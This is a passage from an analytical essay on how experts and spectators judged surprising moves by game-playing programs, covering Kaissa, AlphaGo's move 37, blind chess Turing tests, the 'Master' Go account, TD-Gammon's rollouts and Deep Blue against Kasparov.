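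That move had attracted little attention. Levy thought after move 25 that White had only a marginal advantage, and Kaissa had used just 14 minutes on its clock against Duchess's 59. Byte says that the queen move seemed insignificant when Kaissa made it, but that four moves later Black was plainly in trouble, with its queen badly short of squares. So if Byte is right, the spectators were correct that the program had a bug, but they immediately suspected a defensible move that looked absurd and overlooked the harmful one, which looked ordinary.

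Their guess that the move was an error was still reasonable. Sports Illustrated wrote that the best programs were no match for masters and veered between winning and losing positions. When a program of that period gave away a rook, it had usually made a mistake, although this time it had not.

It is also debatable whether 34...Re8 was a good move. It only delayed a loss, as programs do under the horizon effect, though here the alternative was immediate checkmate. A human player who had seen the queen sacrifice might have played 34...Kg7 anyway, hoping that Duchess would miss it. Kaissa chose its moves as if the opponent would find the best reply. That was probably sensible against another search program, but nobody knows whether Duchess would have found the mate.

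Even a spectator who understood the sacrifice immediately would have learned little about Kaissa's general strength. Programs were already known for finding forced sequences that humans missed. Kaissa's analysis was also patchy. According to Byte, two moves earlier it had classed the white queen's move to a8 as an unimportant threat, and so hadn't fully analysed the line that lost it the game. It won its other three games and shared second place, then lost an exhibition game to Chess 4.6, the new champion.

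### Move 37 as it happened

In the second game in Seoul, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* describes how Aja Huang sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones, copying each move from a monitor beside him. Towards the end of the first hour, he placed AlphaGo's 19th stone, move 37 of the game, in a fairly open area on the right. It was a shoulder hit against a white stone on the fourth line.

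A shoulder hit usually presses down on a third-line stone. White can then push along that line, gaining about two points of territory for each stone, while Black builds a wall on the fourth line that faces the centre. Players regard this as a reasonable trade. AlphaGo offered the same trade one line higher. White would gain about three points for each stone by pushing along the fourth line, and traditional teaching held that Black's wall was not worth that much. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a web page about the game, sums up the old view of the fifth line as too high for territory and too low for influence. The timing was also odd, because AlphaGo turned away from some of its stones in the lower half of the board to play the move.

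Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan, was commentating in English with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board, then picked it up and moved it, apparently thinking that he or somebody else had the position wrong. He called it "a very surprising move". Garlock said, "I thought it was a mistake." Garlock's remark is often attributed to Redmond, which makes it look like a top professional's considered verdict. It is also ambiguous, because a person was copying the moves from a screen, and "a mistake" could mean either a bad move by AlphaGo or a stone in the wrong place.

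Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes a more favourable reaction from a commentator who checked his screens for an error and said, "I think we're seeing an original move." So at least one person watching thought within moments that the move might be new and deliberate.

Lee left the room for a while and took nearly 15 minutes to reply, about an eighth of his two hours of main thinking time. This delay is the most informative reaction because it used up his limited thinking time. It shows that he found the move hard to answer, but not whether he thought it was good, since a player may need just as long to work out how to punish a strange mistake.

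Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo in October and then become an adviser to DeepMind, was also watching. He said he found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he told a reporter, and he kept calling it beautiful. Ten seconds is the shortest time anyone has reported for accepting the move. But he gave that figure after AlphaGo had won, and he had spent five months playing against the program and watching it improve. An expert without that experience would presumably have needed longer.

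AlphaGo won about three hours after the move. Lee told the press that he was speechless, that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game, and that he had not felt ahead at any moment.

### What "one in ten thousand" measured

After the match, Google announced that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The number is an estimate by AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves, not a count from similar positions, and a network's estimates for events this rare may well be off by a large factor.

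AlphaGo played the move that its search had examined most often, and by the end of the search the chance that it would choose move 37 may have been high. The low probability reported for the move was not a measure of that chance. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) treats the move as a question about randomness and probability, which reports of the match made easy to confuse.

With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a random choice had a 1 in 325 chance of landing on any one of them. The network gave move 37 a probability about 30 times lower than that. But most points on a Go board are poor places to play at any moment, and a good predictor has to give many of them tiny probabilities, so plenty of terrible moves would have had similar ratings.

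The number therefore measures only how unusual the move was. As Demis Hassabis points out in the Google Arts & Culture piece, anyone can play an original move by playing at random.

### What stronger engines make of it

Engines stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016 now make it possible to check whether the move was effective. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. David Wu, KataGo's developer, reports that a recent version of its network, which learned from self-play, gives the move about a 25% probability before any search, compared with 1 in 10,000 from the network trained to predict human moves. The move was reasonable Go, and it surprised people mostly because it went against human habit.

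Wu also thinks the move was less important than its reputation suggests. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes at move 37 or in the next few moves, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good.

The steady evaluation is what one would expect if move 37 was excellent. An engine's evaluation is already based on both sides continuing to play well, so even a brilliant move should leave it roughly unchanged, and only mistakes should change it much. The stronger evidence against the move's importance is that other moves were about equally good, so AlphaGo could have played one of them and kept much the same chances.

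This conflicts with DeepMind's account. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still calls move 37 "decisive" and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's current AlphaGo page calls the move pivotal. The stone may well have been useful later, as well-placed stones in open areas often are. But it decided the game only if AlphaGo would have done clearly worse without it, and KataGo's analysis suggests otherwise. Lee's statement that he never felt ahead also fits poorly with a turning point at move 37.

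KataGo's analysis does not support the idea that move 37 was a mistake. KataGo may share some of AlphaGo's biases, because both combine a neural network with search in similar ways, but it learned from different games and plays far better than AlphaGo did.

In 2016 people had only the game's result to go on, and it was weak evidence of the move's quality. Suppose AlphaGo would win 80% of such games after a good move 37 and 70% after a slightly slack one. Someone who thought the two equally likely should become only 53% confident that the move was good after seeing AlphaGo win. Yet the win was enough for commentators to go from suspecting a mistake to celebrating a new idea within an afternoon. They turned out to be right about the move's quality, but if AlphaGo had lost, they would probably have blamed the move, at least until better engines could check it.

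### Lee's move 78

Three days later, Lee played a surprising move of his own. He had lost the first three games, and in the fourth he let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre while he took territory around the edge. He then tried to break into the framework, and at move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly, its position collapsed, and it resigned after move 180. Google's figure for move 78 was also 1 in 10,000, and players came to call the move "God's Touch".

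Hassabis wrote during the match that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate collapsed only around move 87. Until then, an observer relying on that estimate would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

The search procedure explains part of the failure. AlphaGo repeatedly chose which move to examine next by giving each legal move a score,

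score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

and taking the highest. V is the average result of the move in the search so far, P is the probability that the human-trained network gives it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term makes the program try moves it has neglected, but in proportion to P. Other things being equal, a move rated 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus a thousand times smaller than one rated 1 in 10.

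The search found move 37 although its rating was as low as move 78's, probably because the two moves work differently. Wu says that move 37 involves no critical tactics, and that the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. A few trials could therefore return good evaluations and lead the search to try the move more often. Move 78 began a sharp fight whose outcome depended on exact replies. Such a move can easily look bad after a few trials, and the search then turns to other moves. David Ormerod, of the website Go Game Guru, gave a similar explanation soon after the game, before DeepMind had published any analysis of it.

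This better explains why AlphaGo failed to prepare for the move than why it answered wrongly once the move was played. By then it had misjudged the fight itself. Wu says that even today's best Go engines are weakest at deep, precise tactics, where professionals occasionally out-calculate them, but that no human beats them through better general judgment.

Lee's win should also be interpreted as carefully as AlphaGo's. It shows that AlphaGo answered move 78 wrongly, but not that the move would have worked against the best reply. As with move 37, people had a name for the move long before they agreed on exactly how good it was.

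### How some moves become famous

AlphaGo played about 500 moves in the five games, and several startled people. In the first game Lee thought for more than ten minutes after move 102. Kim Seongryong, a Korean 9-dan, believed that this was when Lee realised how strong his opponent was. AlphaGo also surprised observers at the start of the second game, well before move 37. These moves are much less well known than move 37, although Lee reacted almost as strongly to move 102.

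Winning doesn't always improve the reputation of a suspicious move either. Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, includes an assessment that AlphaGo made what looked like a mistake at move 48 of the fifth game, and compares it to the mistake in the middle of the board in game four. AlphaGo won the fifth game, but few people outside Go remember move 48, which may just have been bad. To become famous, a move needs to look wrong, come before a win and lend itself to a good explanation, so famous moves heavily overrepresent cases in which the first verdict was wrong.

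This selection also affects which human moves become famous. Redmond, who went over the fourth game with DeepMind's researchers that night, told Garlock that Lee had been trying the same strategy without success since game two. The strategy became famous only when it worked, so someone who studied move 78 alone would miss the earlier attempts and overestimate how often the strategy beats the program.

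A recording of live commentary can show quite precisely when experts noticed a surprising move and what they first thought of it, before anybody knows who will win. Redmond and Garlock, for example, noticed within seconds that AlphaGo's move 37 was strange. Commentary is a much less reliable guide to whether a move is good, partly because commentators may not know who is ahead. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* describes AlphaGo's first game against Lee, during which its reporter sat with DeepMind's group. About three hours in, Hassabis was passing his phone around among smiling Google executives, because the technical team could see AlphaGo's evaluation. Towards the end, Redmond was still calling the game very close, and shortly before Lee resigned, the public commentators had not settled on who was winning.

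The reaction also came too late to give much warning. Someone who concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo was stronger than the best humans would have done so two days before its third win decided the match on 12 March. But AlphaGo had already beaten Lee the day before move 37, and that win was at least as good a reason to reach the same conclusion.

A fair test of first reactions would start from the full recordings. Someone would list every move by either player that a commentator questioned or praised, note the time and what the commentator said before the result was known, and then grade all the moves with a current engine. The grades should show how many points each move lost as well as whether it was the engine's first choice, since several moves are often nearly equal. The list would include odd moves that were simply weak, and ordinary-looking errors, like Kaissa's queen move, that nobody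 questioned.

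## Blind tests of whether players can tell a machine from a human

The spectators in Toronto and Seoul knew which side was the machine, and this affected how they read its moves. Someone who expects a program to malfunction will take a strange move for a bug. A blind test removes that influence by hiding which side is the machine, so players can judge only from the moves and sometimes the time each one took. It measures how well people detect a machine, which is a different skill from judging its strength or whether its ideas are new, although players' answers often mix the three.

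### Belle in Hamburg

In August 1980 the German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger gave a simultaneous exhibition in Hamburg, playing many opponents at once. One of them, Dieter Steinwender, was secretly playing the moves of the chess computer Belle. His colleague Frederic Friedel organised this while making a television documentary about computer chess, and describes the set-up in *A history of cheating in chess (2)* (2011). Friedel watched the board through binoculars from high above the hall and telephoned each of Pfleger's moves to Ken Thompson in New Jersey, who entered it into Belle. Friedel then sent Belle's reply by radio to an earphone Steinwender was wearing.

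After some hours Pfleger was winning all his games, including this one. At move 49 he missed a clear win, and he ended up losing. The television team immediately asked him whether he had noticed anything unusual. He had not, and he was amazed to hear that a machine had played the game he lost.

Nobody had told Pfleger to look for a machine, and a player in a simultaneous exhibition can spend only a short time at each board. He also had little reason to suspect one, because the chess computers then on sale played like weak amateurs at best, and even the large research programs were no threat to masters (ChessBase, 2022). So the exhibition shows that a grandmaster can play a whole game against a machine without suspecting it, but not how well he would have done if asked to find it. Once he knew, he quickly revised his opinion of machines' strength and remarked that they were playing "quite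 well these days".

A few days later Friedel sent five games from the exhibition to experts around the world and asked them to identify the computer. Most of the chess experts guessed wrong, and most of the computer experts guessed right. The first result is hard to interpret because he gives no numbers. Random guessing would be right one time in five, so the chess experts could have been right 40% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and most of them would still have been wrong. The computer experts' result is better evidence of skill, unless very few of them replied.

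Garry Kasparov, then 17, was one chess expert who got it right. Friedel showed him the printout at the closing dinner of the World Junior Championship in Dortmund, which Kasparov had just won. Kasparov read all five games at once and picked out Belle's, explaining that the others contained short-term tactical errors that a computer would never make. One correct answer could be luck, but his reason was sound, because a program that searches every reply a few moves deep doesn't overlook short tactics.

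The clue worked partly because the other players were presumably amateurs. A human master's game might also have contained no such errors. Kasparov identified the machine by the absence of these errors, so he didn't need to find a brilliant or original move, or even to think that Belle had played well. The computer experts may have used the same clue. If so, knowing which mistakes programs make helped more than being good at chess.

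### Twenty-four players and four kinds of opponent

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) ran a much more careful experiment, which they report in *Turing Tests in Chess*. A Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, asks a judge to tell a machine from a human by its behaviour alone. The judges here were 24 chess players with an average rating of 1564 on the scale of the website Lichess, so most were ordinary amateurs, far below Pfleger's level. Each played eight games, two against each of these opponents:

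- A human rated 1136, who was the same person throughout.
- Maia, a neural network that learned to predict human moves and does no search. This version learned from players rated about 1100.
- Stockfish 16 at level 4 out of 20. At this setting the engine sometimes chooses one of its lower-ranked moves.
- Stockfish 16 at full strength, which is far beyond any human.

The games began at move 10 from roughly equal positions, with five minutes a side. The experimenter played every opponent's move after about ten seconds, so that the engines' speed wouldn't give them away. Participants knew that their main task was to identify the opponent and that the mix of humans and engines might vary. They thought aloud while playing and gave a verdict after each game.

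| Opponent | "Engine" verdicts out of 48 | Share | d′ against the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength Stockfish | 36 | 75% | 1.22 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 63% | 0.87 |
| Maia | 15 | 31% | 0.06 |
| Human | 14 | 29% | – |

The 75% for full-strength Stockfish overstates what the players could detect, because they also called the human an engine in 29% of his games. The last column corrects for this with a standard measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It assumes that each game leaves an impression of how machine-like the opponent was, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that the player answers "engine" when the impression is strong enough. The measure is the distance between the average impressions left by the engine and by the human, in standard deviations:

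d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of the engine's games that players called "engine", F is the share of the human's games that they called "engine", and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For full-strength Stockfish, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.29) is −0.55, which gives 1.22. If a player with this sensitivity saw one game by Stockfish and one by the human, he or she would pick the right one about 81% of the time. The value for Maia implies 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

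These values are only illustrative. Each player gave two verdicts on each opponent, and the human baseline comes from the same players' verdicts, so the verdicts are not independent. If they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 for full-strength Stockfish and from about −0.5 to 0.6 for Maia. The players could clearly tell full-strength Stockfish from this human, but the data don't rule out a modest ability to detect Maia. The baseline also rests on one man's play, and another human might have looked more like a machine.

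Altogether the participants were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. Someone who answered "engine" every time would have scored 75%, though the participants didn't know that three-quarters of their opponents were engines.

The players may have been detecting mainly strength. They usually lost to full-strength Stockfish, lost less often to the weakened version, and mostly beat Maia and the human. The more often an opponent beat them, the more often they called it an engine. Players who ignored style and answered "engine" whenever they were outplayed would have produced similar results. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate style from strength, and recommend repeating the test with opponents of similar ratings. Strength didn't always lead players to the right answer, since they judged the strongest engine then available to be human in 12 of its 48 games.

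In this sample of 24 players, higher-rated players were less likely to call full-strength Stockfish human (a correlation of −0.37) and more likely to call Maia human (0.38). The 95% intervals are about −0.67 to 0.04 and −0.03 to 0.68, so both correlations could be chance, although the paper's conclusion presents them more firmly.

If the pattern is real, skill helps people detect a machine that plays unlike a human but makes them easier to fool with one that imitates humans. Eisma and colleagues suggest that the stronger players were better at recognising human-like moves but didn't realise that an engine could produce them. Kasparov's clue from 1980 would also fail against Maia, which learned to make human mistakes.

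Rating was more clearly related to judgments of strength. The higher a player's rating, the weaker they judged both Maia (a correlation of −0.54) and the human (−0.43) to be, and chance does not easily explain either correlation. This is to be expected, since an opponent at the 1100 level looks weaker to a strong player than to another player rated 1100. Stronger players could therefore judge Maia's strength correctly and still mistake it for a human.

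The recordings also give some reason to doubt that surprise is a good guide to new ideas, because in this experiment it was more a sign of bad moves than of superhuman ones. Eisma and colleagues counted words such as "strange", "weird" and "unexpected" in what the players said. Players used these words most often against the weakened Stockfish, whose play mixed strong moves with artificial errors, and less often against the full-strength version. When the weakened Stockfish missed a checkmate, some players thought that only a human would do that, while others thought they were facing an engine set to play badly.

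### The account called Master

Go professionals took part in a much larger blind test without agreeing to it. On 29 December 2016 an unknown account began beating them on the Korean server Tygem, first as "Magister" and from the next day as "Master". After 30 wins it moved to the Chinese server FoxGo, and by 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none. Nearly all were fast games, with 20 or 30 seconds a move. It played about ten games a day, according to posts in *Who's playing in Tygem?* (2017), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19.

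The first day's opponents ranged from 1-dan to 6-dan. One of them, the Chinese 6-dan Meng Tailing, lost a 275-move game by four and a half points without realising that he was playing a machine. When he reviewed the game, he thought it was his best against Master. According to a summary in the Tygem thread, he thought this was partly because he hadn't known he was playing a machine.

The following day the account beat Park Junghwan, Korea's top player, twice and Ke Jie twice, which took its record to 20–0. Ali Jabarin, a European professional at a tournament in China, had been watching, and wrote in a Facebook post copied into the thread that he didn't know whether it was AlphaGo, but "it's definitely some strong computer". A list of start times in *The Master Files*, another thread on the forum, puts the first game at 19:01 on 29 December, and Jabarin was watching the twentieth just before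 six the next evening. The list doesn't give a time zone, but he evidently reached his conclusion about a day after the first game.

Few of the clues concerned the content of the moves. China Daily's *Unknown master beats top Go players* (2017), written when the account had 45 wins, quotes two leaders of the Chinese national team. Yu Bin, the head coach, pointed to the unbroken run of wins and to the speed, almost a move every five seconds. Hua Xueming, the team leader, noticed that the player had no emotional swings, and made the only remark about Go ideas, which was that the player's approach did not fit human patterns but still worked.

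The results alone were nearly enough to identify the player as a machine. A human who won 80% of games against such opposition would win 20 in a row about 1% of the time, and 60 in a row less than twice in a million attempts. Professionals also knew by then that a machine had beaten Lee Sedol, so a machine was the obvious explanation for an unknown player who never lost. Pfleger had no such precedent in 1980. Jabarin reached the correct conclusion quickly, but only after 20 wins, which was too late to warn of them.

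Players did not work out which machine Master was. Dou (2017) reported in *Is AlphaGo the Master?* on 4 January that almost everyone agreed it was an AI but that they were hotly debating whether it was AlphaGo. In the Tygem thread, one forum member listed four other programs of professional strength, and people looked for hints in the account's name and the crown symbol beside it. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* points out that AlphaGo had played only about a dozen public games. Players therefore had little to compare Master with, and DeepMind had been improving the program in the meantime. The question stayed open until the account's operator posted a message after the 59th win, which the Taipei Times (2017) translates as "I am AlphaGo's Dr Huang". Demis Hassabis confirmed it the same day.

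Ke Jie was shocked by Master's strength, not by discovering that it was a machine. He wrote on 4 January that he had known its identity from the beginning. Jabarin met him on the evening of the 20th win and found him "a bit shocked" and repeating "it's too strong", a scene that Fortune (2017) also reported. According to a rough translation in the forum thread, Ke judged Master much better than another program, Xing Tian, which he put at about the level of the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

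DeepMind's later ratings support him, putting Master at 4,858, more than 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee. Ke had based his mistaken forecast for the Lee match on games by an older version. This time he played the current one and saw within days how strong it was, presumably in part because he lost to it.

The fast games left some doubt about Master's strength at normal speeds. Rémi Coulom told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a faster pace favours the computer, but he expected the results to correlate strongly with those of slow games. Ke lost 3–0 in slow games the following May, which fits that expectation.

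DeepMind hid a program's identity again in 2019, when AlphaStar, its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, played on the public European ladder. Players had to opt in for a chance of meeting it but did not learn which opponent it was. Blizzard, the game's publisher, said anonymity would keep the matches as close as possible to normal ones. Meng's experience suggests this was sensible, because people may play differently once they know they face a machine. AlphaStar reached the highest league and a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind published ratings but not opponents' guesses, so the results don't show how often people detected AlphaStar.

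### A suspected machine that may have been human

Professionals may also have mistaken a human player for a machine. In February 2016, shortly before the Lee match, Korean television reported on a Tygem account named "deepmind" that had become much stronger since December. CutFirstThinkLater summarises the broadcast in *AlphaGo seems to be on Tygem... and it seems quite strong*. Kim Chan Wu, a professional 6-dan who also programs AI, analysed the account's games and thought they showed a machine's calm judgment. In one game the account gave up the centre for profit at the bottom, which he took as a sign that it was choosing the move with the highest chance of winning.

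The programme also said that one opponent had suspected they were playing a robot and beaten it with a deliberately odd opening. Another forum member found that this opponent often played the same opening, no matter whom they faced.

Other posters reported that Aja Huang of DeepMind said he had played the games himself. *AlphaGo playing on Tygem or a silly rumor* (2016), a thread from that May, describes this as the official explanation. Some posters doubted it, because Huang was a European amateur 5-dan and the account had beaten professionals. They suggested that Fan Hui might have used the account, or that AlphaGo sometimes did. Nobody in either thread established who had played the games.

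If the player was human, Kim attributed a machine's style to human moves. He presumably knew what to look for from the account's name. Strong human players also give up territory in one place for a safer lead elsewhere. Only weeks earlier, Myungwan Kim had said that the real AlphaGo played like a human professional against Fan Hui, so there was no agreed description of machine style to test the account against. A fair test would have mixed the account's games with those of other strong accounts and removed the names.

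### Finding the new ideas in a winning streak

Players began looking for new ideas in Master's games before they knew whose program it was. On 3 January a British amateur 4-dan started a separate forum thread to study its interesting moves. Niall Cardin, another British player, told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that many of the moves were "really new and surprising". Master's 60 wins show that it was a strong player, but, as with move 37, they are much weaker evidence that any particular move was good.

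The operator accidentally entered at least two moves that AlphaGo hadn't chosen. On 20 January, Fan Hui and Huang disclosed one such error in the ninth game and another in the thirty-ninth. Until then, anyone studying those games for the machine's ideas could have mistaken the errors for deliberate moves with a deep purpose.

The winning streak also weakened professionals' trust in their own sense of what was playable. In the 55th game, Chen Yaoye, a 9-dan, played Master during a live broadcast while Meng sat beside him suggesting moves. According to a translation in the Tygem thread, Meng asked why Chen wouldn't play a certain move and what the refutation was. Meng laughed and swore when Chen said he didn't know, only that it didn't feel like the right move, which both of them would probably have considered reason enough a week earlier.

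## Later checks of programs and moves that experts had judged

By the early 1990s, backgammon players could test a move without relying on their feel for it, because computers had become fast enough to play out a single position thousands of times. Chess players can now analyse Deep Blue's 1997 games with far stronger engines. Go researchers have gone further by training programs solely to beat the engines that professionals study with. These tests confirmed some of the experts' verdicts and reversed others, including one that had stood for about 30 years.

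### How a rollout tests a backgammon play

In backgammon each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 points, according to dice rolls, and then off the board. Each player numbers the points from their own end, so a checker travels from the 24 point down to the 1 point. A checker alone on a point is exposed, because an opponent who lands there hits it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent. The winner takes the stake, or twice the stake if the loser has not yet taken any checkers off, which is called a "gammon". The equity of a position is the average amount a player should win from it.

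Luck makes the result of a single game very weak evidence about any one play. In a rollout, a program starts from the position after each candidate play and plays both sides to the end several thousand times with different dice. The play with the better average is presumed correct, and the gap in equity measures how much worse the other is. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the method as new but rapidly becoming standard among experts, although one decision usually took several hours of computing.

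A short calculation shows why a rollout needs so many games. If a quarter of all games end in gammons, the result of one game has a standard deviation s of about 1.3 times the stake. When a program plays out each of two candidates n times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

s × √(2/n).

With 10,000 games for each play, the standard error is 0.018, which is small enough to detect a difference of a tenth of the stake clearly, but not a hundredth. For a difference of a hundredth to be twice the standard error, the program would need about 135,000 games for each play, unless the tester reduced the luck in some other way, such as giving both plays the same dice.

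Repeating rollouts doesn't help if the program misplays one kind of position. Tesauro reports that this worried experts less than one might expect, because they had found rollouts trustworthy even from Expert Backgammon, a commercial program of intermediate strength. This held for normal positions without too much contact between the two sides, but the program was less reliable for decisions about doubling the stakes.

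Tesauro also explains how TD-Gammon could choose well while evaluating badly. Its equity estimates were commonly off by a tenth of the stake or more, and choosing like a master often requires much finer distinctions. But the candidate plays in one position lead to very similar positions, which the network misjudges by similar amounts. If the true equities are E₁ and E₂ and the errors are e₁ and e₂, the program sees a difference of

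(E₁ − E₂) + (e₁ − e₂),

and the errors cancel when they are nearly equal. This is less reassuring when two plays lead to different types of game.

### What experts could learn by playing TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon's network estimated how likely each side was to win normally or with a gammon. After every move, Tesauro's training rule shifted the estimates for earlier positions towards the latest estimate, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network chose the moves for both sides from the start of training, when its weights were random and a game could last several thousand moves. With only the positions of the checkers as input, it reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. The versions that experts encountered also drew on human ideas, because they used hand-made inputs from Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games.

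The developers invited Bill Robertie, a former world champion, to White Plains to test the program. In *Learning from the Machine*, Robertie describes the 31-game exhibition match he played there. According to Tesauro, version 1.0 lost 13 points (a point is one original stake) in 51 games against Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis in late 1991. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games against top players at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. Version 2.1 then lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games, and he trailed until the last game.

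These results show that TD-Gammon was close to the best players, but not how close. Over 40 games, luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of about eight points, even without the doubling cube, which makes the swings larger. A one-point loss is therefore compatible with either side being better by 0.4 points a game. Robertie had estimated the whole gap between version 1.0 and world-class play at only 0.2 to 0.25 points a game. To find out whether the program's unusual plays were good, the experts had to examine them one at a time.

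### The slot

One of those plays comes up when a player opens with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 and must decide how to use the 1. For 30 years nearly every expert used it to "slot", moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, where it stood alone. The opponent could hit it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls. If the opponent missed, the player could usually bring up a second checker and own one of the most valuable blocking points on the board. TD-Gammon preferred to "split" the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point, which is less ambitious and much less risky.

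In 1992 Robertie published an article about TD-Gammon in the magazine Inside Backgammon. It included a rollout by the program in which the split came out ahead of the slot. A few top players tried the split, had some notable tournament successes with it, and won others over. Tesauro writes that by March 1995 nearly all players chose the split and the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

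Human players had generally misjudged the slot long before any machine results contradicted them, and an expert would have needed enormous patience to test it by hand. Once a strong program existed, players quickly accepted the correction because the rollout measured how much worse the slot was. The tournament successes were weaker evidence, since one opening play has little effect on who wins a tournament, but they probably persuaded more people.

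The players went slightly too far when they abandoned the slot completely for the roll of 2-1. Rollouts by stronger programs later put it about level with the split, and good players now use both. The earlier tests gave little reason to drop it. If the true difference is around a hundredth of the stake, rollouts of a few thousand games could not have settled the question. The results may also have been biased, because the program that recommended the split played both sides. The old experts were wrong about 4-1 and 5-1, for which the split is still preferred.

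### A play that nobody questioned

In the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit an enemy checker and make his 4 point, and the other two to move a pair of checkers from the 11 point to the 7 point to block his opponent. Three world-class commentators, Kent Goulding, Nack Ballard and Robertie, approved of the play. Tesauro found it hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else.

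TD-Gammon played the first half the same way but used the other two 4s to move a pair of back checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By traditional standards this was wrong for two reasons, because experts rated the 21 point as a better defensive point than the 17 point and the 7 point as a better blocking point than the 11 point. In an extensive rollout, TD-Gammon's play did better by nearly a tenth of the stake. Most experts accepted the result, and some concluded that they had generally undervalued the 17 point.

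None of the experts had doubted Sylvester's play, so they had no reason to check it until a program chose a different one. The commentators had not thought of the better play, and that kind of mistake is harder to catch than a wrong verdict on a move they can see. For most of the several years between the match and the correction, no program was strong enough to find the better play.

### Kit Woolsey's assessment

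Kit Woolsey, a leading analyst rated third in the world when Tesauro wrote, gave the most thorough expert judgment of TD-Gammon. He studied dozens of the program's games and rolled out all the difficult decisions. He concluded that "its positional judgment is far better than mine" and that it was especially good at choosing between bold and safe plays. He claimed an advantage only in small technical areas where a human can calculate the right play, such as bringing checkers home past an enemy outpost.

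Woolsey chose the decisions because they were difficult, whether or not anyone had found them surprising, and he reported weaknesses as well as strengths, so his study is much closer to a fair test than any collection of famous moves. But he relied on computer rollouts, so his verdict was not independent of the machines. He also gave Tesauro a written opinion without counts, so we can't tell how often he had first rejected a play that the rollouts supported.

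Robertie was more cautious. He thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans and had found new strategies in at least a few cases. By 1995 both men credited the program with real ideas, and analysis with stronger programs has since confirmed most of what they said. Although backgammon experts had been wrong about the game for decades, they quickly recognised a machine that played it better.

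### A rook move with no purpose

Chess experts had no equivalent of the rollout when they faced Deep Blue, and Garry Kasparov had to judge its moves while playing against it. After losing the first game of their 1996 match, he wrote in Time magazine that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence" across the board when the computer offered a pawn. By the time he wrote the essay, he had learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would win the pawn back. The move was good, as he had thought, but ordinary search had produced it.

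Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 rematch against Deep Blue. According to the game score in the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Blue's last move was 44...Rd1, which moved a rook to the far end of the board while two white pawns were about to promote. Kasparov pushed one of the pawns, and Deep Blue's side resigned.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it had picked one at random (Finley, 2012, *Did a Computer Bug Help Deep Blue Beat Kasparov?*). The team fixed the bug between games. Campbell said that Kasparov took the odd move for a sign of superior intelligence and never considered a bug. If so, Kasparov made the opposite mistake to the spectators of 1977, who took Kaissa's sound rook sacrifice for a malfunction.

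It is doubtful that this misreading cost Kasparov the match. The popular story merges two of Deep Blue's moves, a random one in a lost position and one it chose after long calculation in a winning position late in the second game. Finley's article places the crucial move at the end of the first game or the start of the second, "depending on who's telling the story", but the remark it quotes from the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, about an "incredibly refined move", fits the later move.

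The evidence from 1997 also suggests that the rook move was not what shook Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, describe him as exuberant when answering questions after the first game, and say that the machine's play had exactly matched his expectations. Their detailed account of the match does not mention the rook move. A week after the match, Kasparov called the second game decisive and said that it had ruined his concentration. He may have puzzled over the rook move that night and still felt confident the next day, but the only evidence here that it shook him is a statement by one of his opponents, published 15 years later.

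Experts also misjudged how close the first game was. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, nearly everyone who watched it predicted a rout by Kasparov. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the queens came off the board. A forecaster who knew this should have expected less from Kasparov.

### 36.axb5 and 37.Be4

In the second game Deep Blue, playing White, had a strong position after 35 moves. It could move its queen to b6 and start taking Kasparov's weak pawns. But in notes from 1997, the grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that if White took two pawns, Kasparov could push his own pawn to e4, which would open lines for his bishop and queen and give him real counterplay. Most programs of the time, including Fritz and Hiarcs, went for the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5, then played 37.Be4, blocking the pawn Kasparov needed to advance. Kasparov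 never got any counterplay, and he resigned after White's 45th move.

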